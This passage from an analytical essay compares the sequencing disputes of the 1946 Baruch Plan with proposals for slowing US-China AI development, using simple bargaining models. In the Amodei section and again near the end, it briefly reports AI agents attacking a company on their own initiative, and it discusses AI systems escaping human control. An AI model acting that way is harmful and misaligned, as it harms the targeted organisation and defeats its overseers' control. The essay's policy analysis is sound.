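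International ownership would make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could lawfully run an enrichment plant, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but other governments would have some warning and could seize the plants on theirs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode's lessons for AI and other technologies, that denaturing does not work as the consultants believed, so the warning might have been shorter than they hoped.

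The consultants wanted to leave the timetable to the negotiators, but Acheson's committee objected. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes the dispute. Vannevar Bush, who had run American wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. If the United States gave up the bomb in a single step, he argued, the Soviet Union would be the stronger power. General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, asked "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The consultants feared that a schedule would advertise distrust of Moscow, but they agreed to write a section on stages because otherwise somebody else would have written it.

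That section left most of the order to be negotiated. The Authority would first take control of raw materials, and the United States would hand over plants and information later. Acheson wrote in his covering letter that the United States would have to stop making bombs at some stage, but not necessarily at the start.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the proposal to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch knew little about atomic energy, but Congress trusted him. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee agreed to confirm him without a hearing once it had a written assurance that there would be no treaty and no disclosures without safeguards. He therefore had little room to offer early concessions, and he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report.

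Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the speech Baruch gave on 14 June. He kept the international authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added punishments for specific offences, including illegally possessing a bomb, separating material for one, and seizing or interfering with the authority's plants. He wanted to remove the veto held by the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council in cases where a country had broken its promises on atomic energy. He argued there would be no time for debate, because a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

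Delegates praised the speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it was unnecessary. If a great power broke the treaty and built bombs, the others could go to war without the Security Council's permission, and a Council vote would not make them fight if they were unwilling. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and suggest that Baruch trapped himself by telling the American public how much the veto mattered.

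The veto mattered to Moscow because the United States and its allies could outvote the Soviet Union in every United Nations body. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, expected the Authority to be American in practice. Without a Soviet veto, the American-led majority could have declared the Soviet Union a violator and given an American attack legal cover.

The stages gave Moscow another reason to object. Baruch said the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and share its full know-how only once the control system was in "effective operation" and the punishments were in place. He did not say how long this would take or who would decide that it had happened. The Authority, however, would survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's, as one of its earliest tasks. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained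 to the president in July that Moscow had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its ore. The United States was asking Moscow to give up both before Washington decided whether to go ahead with the plan.

### Gromyko's opposite order

On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and within six months each would pass laws to punish violators on its territory. Meanwhile, two committees would study how to exchange scientific information and how to check compliance. The Security Council veto would remain. Gromyko argued that the secret of atomic energy could not belong to one country forever, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*.

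The American ambassador in Moscow, Walter Bedell Smith, called the proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in a telegram a week later (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, 1946). He thought its purpose was to win the moral high ground and distract attention from inspection. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that bans without controls had failed before. He recalled that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and germ warfare in 1925, yet the major powers had entered the Second World War with large stocks, according to a newspaper report of the debate (*Soviet's Proposal*, Papers Past).

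Negotiators never completed the American timetable, so the first table follows the order that the Acheson-Lilienthal report and Baruch's speech imply.

| American order | What the United States would hold | What the Soviet Union would hold |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty creates the Authority | Bombs, bomb plants and freedom to make more bombs | Secret research and ore, with a promise not to build a bomb |
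| The Authority surveys uranium and thorium | The same, plus knowledge of Soviet resources | A programme that is easier for outsiders to find |
| The Authority takes over mines and dangerous plants by stages | Bombs, experienced engineers and fewer plants of its own | No plants of its own for making bomb material |
| The controls are working | No bombs, but people who know how to make them | No bombs and much less experience |

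Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have made the largest concession near the beginning.

| Soviet order | What the United States would hold | What the Soviet Union would hold |
|---|---|---|
| The ban takes effect | Bombs that it must destroy, and its plants | Secret research and ore, with a promise not to build a bomb |
| Three months later | Plants and know-how, but no bombs | The same research, still without inspectors, and a much larger army |
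| Six months later | The same | The same, with Soviet courts judging any Soviet violation |
| The Security Council considers controls | Whatever inspection Moscow accepts | More scientific information and a veto over enforcement |

Each government had proposed a sequence of steps in which the other took the larger risk. A simple model illustrates how much trust this required. Suppose a completed agreement is worth G to one side, and that side would lose E if the other quit at the worst moment. If it thinks the other will finish with probability t, it should go ahead only when tG > (1 − t)E, or t > E/(E + G). Let G be 1 for both sides, and suppose the American sequence exposes the Soviet Union to a loss of 3 and the United States to a loss of 0.25. Moscow must then be more than 75 per cent sure that Washington will finish, while Washington needs to be only more than 20 per cent sure of Moscow.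 Gromyko's sequence reverses these figures, so Washington would need to be more than 75 per cent sure and Moscow more than 20 per cent.

Smaller alternating steps would have helped. If neither side could lose more than 0.5, each would need to be only about 33 per cent sure that the other would reciprocate. But the most important concessions were hard to divide. Once the Soviet Union had revealed the location of a secret plant, it could not take that information back. The United States could have destroyed its bombs a few at a time, but it had only 13 even at the end of 1947, so a handful hidden by either side would have mattered a great deal.

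### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". The commission then asked its scientific committee whether control was technically possible. In October the committee reported that it had found no scientific reason to think control was impossible. The Soviet member complained, however, that the available information, most of which came from the United States, was incomplete.

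Moscow softened its position on inspection that autumn. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, traces the change through cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 12 October, Skobeltsyn warned that the Soviet delegation seemed to oppose any verification. Molotov attacked the Baruch Plan in a speech at the end of the month, but in November Stalin let him propose permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council. Holloway cautions that Stalin and Molotov's close attention to the talks does not show that they wanted an agreement. They also wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its atomic monopoly, and offering a reasonable-looking alternative served that purpose.

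On 30 December the commission adopted a report based largely on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Security Council could not act on the report without Soviet agreement, and Baruch resigned. The US Energy Department's history *International Control* (OSTI) treats the plan as having failed by early 1947, though the talks continued for almost three more years.

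The two governments' positions on sequence later moved closer on paper. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed regular inspections of mines and nuclear plants, with special inspections if anyone suspected a violation. In October 1948 it offered to let the ban and the controls take effect at the same time. Most other governments still preferred the American plan, because the Soviet one left dangerous plants under national control and enforcement to the Security Council. The order of concessions was therefore only part of the disagreement, and a simultaneous exchange would not have helped if the two sides disagreed about which controls were good enough.

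The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the first American test. Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, and the United Nations suspended the talks in November.

### An offer with no threat attached

The Baruch Plan had some features of compellence. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, so the plan would have required him to stop work already under way. Gromyko objected to the American attitude, telling the commission that no country had the right to say "either accept our plan or we will refuse to conclude the convention" (Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*). The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the commission was meeting.

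But Baruch set no deadline and threatened no penalty for refusal. The punishments in his plan were for countries that joined and then cheated, which makes them deterrence. If a country stayed out, the United States would go on building bombs, which Stalin expected it to do anyway. In Schelling's model, the chance of punishment for continuing, q, was close to zero, so the Soviet Union would have agreed only if it liked the deal itself. We can therefore learn little from the plan's failure about how Stalin would have answered an ultimatum.

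The United States had a monopoly on the bomb but left any threat to use it unspoken. Byrnes had hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet government easier to deal with, and he turned to international control after finding that it did not. Stalin may have doubted that Washington would use the weapon over an ordinary diplomatic dispute. By mid-1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the Truman administration had lost hope in international control and was negotiating mainly for propaganda, as was Moscow. If it no longer expected or much wanted Soviet compliance, it would have had little reason to threaten Moscow for refusing.

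### Bertrand Russell's ultimatum

The plan carried no threat against a Soviet refusal, and some people wanted to add one. The best known was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his pacifism during the First World War. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued several times that the United States should use its atomic monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy, and threaten war if it refused. He expected that the Soviet Union would otherwise get the bomb and a far worse war would follow.

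Accounts differ on how far Russell went. One listener remembered him saying in a speech that the only way to prevent such a war was for the United States to attack first. After newspapers reported a November 1948 speech in similar terms, Russell wrote to *The Times* that he had not urged immediate war, but had said that the democracies should be ready to use force and should make this clear to Moscow. Of these two positions, only the conditional threat described in his letter would have been compellence. In a 1959 BBC interview he said he had thought the Soviet government would probably give way, but accepted that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

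In his 1949 book *If Russia Strikes*, the American military writer George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to drop atomic bombs on Soviet nuclear facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan. Several American generals also favoured preventive action.

Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why Washington never tried it. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and some officials thought that starting a war was against American principles. The air force had few bombs and struggled to assemble and deliver them. American planners did not know where many of the Soviet facilities were. A strike would probably have started a general war, in which the Red Army could have occupied much of Europe for at least a year. Western Europe was therefore exposed to retaliation, as Seoul was in 1994.

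Overconfidence also played a part. In 1944 Bush and the chemist James Conant had advised that other countries could catch up within four years, but one American war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Groves thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to use it. Officials who expected another decade of monopoly had little reason to risk a war in 1947. American military strength and alarm also peaked at the wrong times for an ultimatum. The United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 and more than 100 in 1949, and public support for a preventive war grew appreciably only after 1950, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

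Russell's prediction that Moscow would yield was never tested. Stalin did not seem very afraid of atomic bombs and thought his army could offset them, which suggests he might have resisted. But he never had to choose between his atomic programme and a war over it.

The Baruch Plan could also have made an attack easier, because its survey of Soviet ore and facilities would have given American planners some of the targets they lacked. This was one of Moscow's reasons for rejecting inspection. If Washington had made Russell's threat while asking for the survey, Moscow would have had even more reason to keep inspectors out.

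### Would Stalin have accepted any terms?

Some historians think Stalin would have refused whatever the Americans offered. In their 2008 book on the bomb and the origins of the Cold War, Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko describe him as fully committed to building his own bomb after August 1945. Holloway cites Gromyko, who said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb.

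Others put more weight on the American terms. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other required for an agreement. In a 1982 article, Larry Gerber linked the plan to a wider US effort to organise the postwar world on American terms, which the Soviet Union was bound to resist.

Gromyko's recollection supports both sides. He went on to say that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If Stalin wanted a bomb because he expected the United States to keep its own, his refusal depended partly on how far he trusted the American promise, and Baruch's stages gave him no reason to trust it more. If he would have wanted a bomb regardless, better terms would only have made his refusal look worse. The Soviet crash programme does not settle the question either, since North Korea later built up a nuclear programme while bargaining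 over it.

The United States could have tested Stalin more fairly by offering to stop making bombs at the start of the process. It had so few bombs in stock that it would have lost little by pausing production for some months, and a Soviet refusal would then have been better evidence about him. Acheson's letter had left this option open, but Baruch did not use it.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had several causes, each of which might have been enough. They doubt that better-run negotiations would have succeeded without much larger changes, such as Stalin's death in 1945, fewer conflicts over Europe and Asia, or rough equality in nuclear and conventional forces. They acknowledge that historians know far less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Their judgement is persuasive about a complete agreement, but it does not rule out a smaller one, such as a temporary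 production freeze, which neither government seriously explored.

### What Zaidi and Dafoe take from it for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe's most hopeful lesson is that a proposal that sounds naive can very quickly become official policy. Less than a year after Hiroshima, the United States formally offered to hand its most powerful weapon to an international body. But much of the support was shallow. Some of Baruch's team backed international control only if the United States did not have to compromise, and Truman picked Baruch largely to satisfy Congress. A leading state's offer to limit its AI programme could likewise come from people who expect the rival to refuse.

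Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that negotiating carries risks. Negotiators may reveal how advanced their country's programme is, or raise public hopes that they can't meet. Truman may have lost bargaining power by committing the United States to international control before the Soviet Union had offered anything. They also doubt that any monitoring scheme in 1946 could have given the Americans enough information without looking like a mortal threat to Moscow.

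Secrecy protected the United States but also misled it. Much of the American public believed in a single "atomic secret" without which the Soviet Union could not build a bomb, though scientists repeatedly explained that the basic physics was already public and that industry and expertise mattered more. A government that thinks its AI lead depends on a few closely guarded methods could make the same mistake and hold out for terms that only a long-lasting lead would justify.

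Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons, including that its dangers are harder to picture than a destroyed city. They also note that additional nuclear weapons matter less once a country can survive an attack and retaliate, whereas nobody has yet identified a similar plateau for AI. Baruch's order of concessions therefore looks worse for a rival in AI. In 1946 the United States would have added some bombs to its stock while the Authority got ready. A leader that kept training more capable systems during the early stages of an AI agreement, as some current proposals would allow, might become so much stronger that it no longer needed the later stages.

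Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a powerful monopoly over a dangerous technology may be less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, citing the weaker International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. Partial measures did prove easier to agree on, but by then the Soviet Union had its own bombs, and the agency did not require either superpower to give up its weapons. The agency is therefore a better precedent for two AI powers that want to restrain other countries than for a leading power that wants to stop its main rival.

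## Demanding that only the rival stop

An AI leader could keep training and demand that its rival stop, which would favour the leader much as Baruch's stages favoured the United States. It could also propose that both slow down, that both stop, or that it pause first. The table compares these four options using the invented numbers from the earlier example, in which the leader has a 0.7 probability of winning a conflict today and the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that the leader will carry out its threat. The last column shows how much compensation would make agreeing as good as refusing.

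| Order | Who gains power | What the rival must trust | Leader's later chance of winning | Compensation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival stops and the leader continues | The leader, at every step | The leader's restraint, for as long as the halt lasts | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Both slow down and the leader keeps its margin | Neither, unless the leader also widens the margin | That the leader is really slowing and won't pull away | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.15 to 0.25 |
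| Both stop at an agreed threshold | Neither at first, then perhaps the rival as it catches up | That the leader has no hidden training and won't restart | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| The leader pauses first and the rival matches it | The rival, until it matches the pause | That the pause is real and will continue | 0.6 | 0.05 |

### The rival stops and the leader continues

Few people openly propose a one-sided halt. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, came close in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give its owner a decisive military advantage, and wanted the United States and its allies to get there first. Once their victory was clear, they would offer to leave China's government alone and share the peaceful benefits in exchange for China accepting a non-proliferation regime.

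By then China might need little compensation, because it would have little left to protect. The difficulty comes earlier, when China can still see the offer approaching. In the worked example, the leader's chance of winning rises by 20 percentage points. Under Powell's condition, a rise that large would make a declining state fight at once if fighting would destroy a tenth of the stake, but not if it would destroy a fifth. The rival could try sabotage instead of war. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) writes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China "like a closing window". He cites a warning by the research group FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence.

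The leading state might also stop needing the deal. Delaney describes how a state with a large enough lead could use it to interfere with other countries' AI development and then build an economic and military advantage.

### Both slow down and the leader keeps its margin

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers should slow down so that safety work could keep up. He gave two reasons. AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

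Amodei's plan has three steps. Developers would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. He does not want to halt training. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and the renting of chips abroad.

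The restrictions matter to the plan because Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead. If they are six months ahead and cut their pace by a third, they will make eight months of progress in a year while the rival, still at full speed, makes twelve. Their lead will fall to two months after a year and disappear after eighteen months. To keep the full lead, they have to make the rival slow by a third as well. Amodei would start with chip restrictions, which don't require China's agreement.

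Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Amodei expects the restrictions and tighter security to widen the American lead over three to five years, and NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes him as wanting it "as large as possible". In the worked example, the rival needs 0.15 to agree if the lead stays constant, but 0.25 if the restrictions raise the leader's chance of winning to 0.8. The restrictions also make refusal less attractive. If they cut what the rival can expect when left alone from 0.5 to 0.4, the figure falls to 0.2. But that assumes the leader threatens to attack if the rival refuses. Amodei makes no such threat against China, and without it the figure rises to 0.3.

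He sets out four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on uses such as AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. According to Kumari, he wants any agreement to have strong verification or be narrow enough that cheating would not bring an existential military advantage. A narrow agreement requires less trust but does less to slow either side.

Amodei places a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves just below a full pause, and models it on SALT, the American-Soviet arms limitation talks that began in 1969. In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside, whereas satellites could count the missiles SALT capped. Sinha also notes that the 1963 test ban left out underground tests because other countries could not reliably detect them from a distance.

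The plan gives China little reason to slow down voluntarily. In WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society, asked what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing. One answer would be to lift some chip restrictions each time China verifiably slowed, which would turn an unconditional embargo into a bargain. But Amodei relies on the restrictions to make the American slowdown possible, so he can hardly offer to lift them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still combined talks with China and "holding the line on export controls" in November, and called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

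### Both stop at an agreed threshold

The most detailed plan for a mutual halt is MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its executive council. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms could otherwise get around the training limit. It might last for decades.

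This would be a demand to stop, since the United States and China have both already trained models above the compute limit. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and an open model from OpenAI took slightly more. Existing models would stay in use, so the leading country would start with better ones. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its technological lead.

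The United States would also keep its advantage in computing power. It has 74 per cent of the world's total, according to a White House report that Kumari cites by way of *Fortune*. If the agreement collapsed, American companies could restart training on a much larger scale than Chinese ones. China would therefore have to trust that Washington would not wait for a convenient moment to leave. A plan to reduce both sides' chip stocks during the halt would ease this worry, but the United States would have to destroy or give away far more chips than China.

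Suppose the halt lets the rival close some of the gap, so that the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.55. In the worked example, the rival then needs no compensation. The leader would still keep 0.65 of the stake, more than the 0.55 it could expect if it made its threat and the rival refused. So a leader can gain from a halt that narrows its lead, because the halt avoids the risk of a damaging conflict.

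Countries that stayed outside the coalition would first face export controls, sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt any attempt to build superintelligence, by force if necessary. This threat is believable against a small state when both great powers back it, and Harriman hoped to arrange something similar with Moscow against China in 1963. It does not help if the holdout is China or the United States. Scher and colleagues expect countries to join once they understand the danger, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

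A leader could use pressure to create that will. The engineer Eric Drexler calls pressure "coercive cooperation" when its purpose is a shared outcome. The purpose matters because, in the worked example, a certain threat was enough to secure a mutual halt but not a one-sided halt.

But the leader may be the only one who thinks the outcome would benefit both sides. The Truman administration presented the Baruch Plan as good for everyone, but Moscow saw it as a plan to preserve an American monopoly. A leader that wanted to use coercive cooperation would probably have to negotiate the terms of the halt with its rival, and use the threat only to get the rival to negotiate.

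### The leader pauses first and asks to be matched

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to reduce tension without threats, which he called graduated reciprocation. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule whether or not the other has promised anything, and invites a response. The first side lets the other check what it has done, and keeps enough strength to defend itself. If the other side reciprocates, the first takes a larger step.

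Mikhail Gorbachev tried something similar with nuclear tests. He stopped Soviet testing on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima, invited the United States to join him, and extended the moratorium several times. The Reagan administration tested more than 20 devices in the meantime. It argued that the Soviet Union had just finished a round of tests, that nobody could verify a ban well enough, and that American weapons needed testing. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987. The pause did allow American scientists to set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site in 1986.

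President George H. W. Bush had more success. On 27 September 1991 he announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked Moscow to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later, and within a year the two sides had withdrawn thousands of weapons. There was no treaty and there were no inspections, so Washington and Moscow could later disagree about whether Russia had done everything it pledged.

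The two sides' interests explain much of the difference. In 1985 the United States wanted new weapons and needed tests to develop them. In 1991 the weapons in question had lost most of their military use, and after the failed coup in Moscow that August both governments feared that the Soviet state might lose control of them. AI training resembles the nuclear tests of 1985 in that the rival wants the systems that training would produce. How far it also resembles the 1991 case depends on how much the rival fears losing control of AI. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that reciprocation works best when neither side much wants what it is giving up.

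A leader that paused just after finishing a large training run would also invite the reply that Reagan's officials gave Gorbachev. It would do better to pause before a run that everyone expected.

How long the United States could pause while waiting for China's answer depends on how quickly Chinese companies would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest one would take about six months if the United States paused alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that domestic limits would slow China too, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying those models, six months is too short an estimate. The blog post *America First* discusses whether the United States might be far enough ahead to slow down without anyone else's agreement.

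Suppose the leader's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.6 while it waits. A rival that then matches the pause can count on 0.3. Osgood's method carries no threat, so a rival that only wants to catch up would refuse and expect 0.5. But with the 60 per cent chance of disaster considered earlier, refusing is worth only 0.2, so the rival does better to match the pause. In this example, the fear of losing control gives the rival a reason to stop, as the threat did elsewhere.

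A more general model gives a similar result. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, consider two states that each choose to race or pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which they base on expert surveys. The other variables are the gap between the states, the winner's advantage, the harm a catastrophe would do, and how uncertain the states are about whether anyone can build superintelligence. Four situations can result:

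- Both states pause, because racing is too dangerous whatever the other does.
- Both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both would prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- The leader pauses and the rival races, hoping to overtake it.

The last possibility is the main danger in pausing first. A simplified version of the model, with invented chances of winning, shows when it arises. Suppose a safe victory is worth 1, defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. If the leader has paused, the rival has a 0.2 chance of winning if it pauses too, and a 0.6 chance if it races and avoids catastrophe. With a 0.15 chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.85 × 0.6 − 0.15C, so the rival will race unless it thinks a catastrophe is more than about 2.1 times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is worth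 0.3 instead, because the winner shares some of the benefits, that threshold falls to about 1.15.

Sinha reads Amodei's plan as an attempt to avoid this danger with chip restrictions, and objects that in the model the rival stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. The objection is too strong. If restrictions cut the rival's chance of winning to 0.1 if it pauses and 0.3 if it races, C need only exceed about 1.03 for it to pause. But if the rival also concludes that the leader means to dominate it, it will expect defeat to be worse and have more reason to race.

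Roussel and colleagues think fear of losing control is rising. They cite open letters by scientists and polls, including one in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Their paper has not yet been peer reviewed, and American polls are weak evidence about officials in Beijing.

### The case for asking only the rival to stop

The usual defence of a one-sided demand is that the leader is more trustworthy. In a May 2026 paper on the AI rivalry, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead because the leading countries can shape the rules for AI. Amodei, in a passage that Bauschard quotes, says that Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that China could dominate democracies militarily even if its projects avoided those risks. Aschenbrenner adds that a lead provides a margin for safety,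 because a developer with no close rival has time to be careful.

The case for stopping only the rival has some merit. If two independent projects each have a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 28 per cent. Stopping the rival's project would reduce that to 15 per cent, and perhaps lower if the leader then took more care. Rendall and colleagues suggest that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, and a halt by the rival would remove that fear.

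Stopping only the rival would not remove competition among the leader's own companies. Amodei blames commercial incentives for a race to the bottom, and says that less severe incidents like the attack on Hugging Face have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Bauschard notices that Amodei is inconsistent, since he worries that AI systems will escape human control but assumes, when discussing China, that they will obey whichever state owns them. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* says that a catastrophic loss of control "would not distinguish between members and non-members".

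Even a leader that really was the more responsible of the two could not promise that its next president would be.

Another defence is that a mutual halt cannot be verified. If the rival might cheat undetected, a leader that had stopped could find itself behind, whereas one that kept training would be protected against this. This is probably the better argument, because it holds even if the leader does not want to dominate anyone.

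However, a one-sided halt requires the leader to find the same hidden sites in the rival's territory as a mutual halt would. It removes only the rival's inspection of the leader, which would have reassured the rival. If the rival assigns probability h to the leader secretly continuing to train, it needs about 0.15 + 0.2h to accept a mutual halt. At h = 1, this is 0.35, the same as for an openly one-sided halt. Poor verification therefore makes both kinds of halt harder to agree on, and a leader could protect itself more easily by keeping its chips and staff ready to restart than by demanding that only the rival stop.

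The size of the lead matters too. An article in Lawfare argues that the smaller the gap between two powers, the more sense a truce makes, so that both get transformative AI at about the same time and the balance of power survives. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is also strongest when the powers are nearly equal, so a truce may be most valuable when it is hardest to keep. A small lead doesn't help a one-sided demand, though, because the leader can threaten less and the rival has more to lose by stopping.

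### How Washington and Beijing have answered

Neither government welcomed Amodei's plan. China's foreign ministry warned on 14 September against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook", as WYSO reported. The commerce ministry took the essay as more proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". Stan points out that the ministry was treating one executive's views as White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. A Chinese researcher noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.

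Beijing has its own fears about AI. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that foreign powers could now use it to find weaknesses in China's infrastructure at scale and carry out complex attacks. This is a fear of what the United States might do with AI, and in Roussel and colleagues' model such a fear increases the winner's advantage, which makes racing more attractive. A fear of losing control of AI would make racing less attractive.

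President Trump rejected a slowdown on the same day, calling the idea part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. He and Amodei disagree about pace, but NDTV notes that both want to stop China from catching up.

When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the two governments nevertheless set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which the Americans call the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese call the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. On 16 November the United States tightened its controls on remote access to chips. Three days later the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed that humans should remain in control of major military action. Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should remain in control of nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen meeting produced no commitment to slow AI development.

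These agreements were possible partly because they don't change the balance of power. Neither country has to give up chips or training runs to report an accident or keep an officer in charge of a missile. The incident channel could still affect later bargaining if the two governments use it candidly. A Chinese official who reads about American AI agents attacking a company on their own initiative, or an American official who reads about a similar failure in China, would have better evidence than an open letter provides that the danger comes from the technology as well as from the other side.
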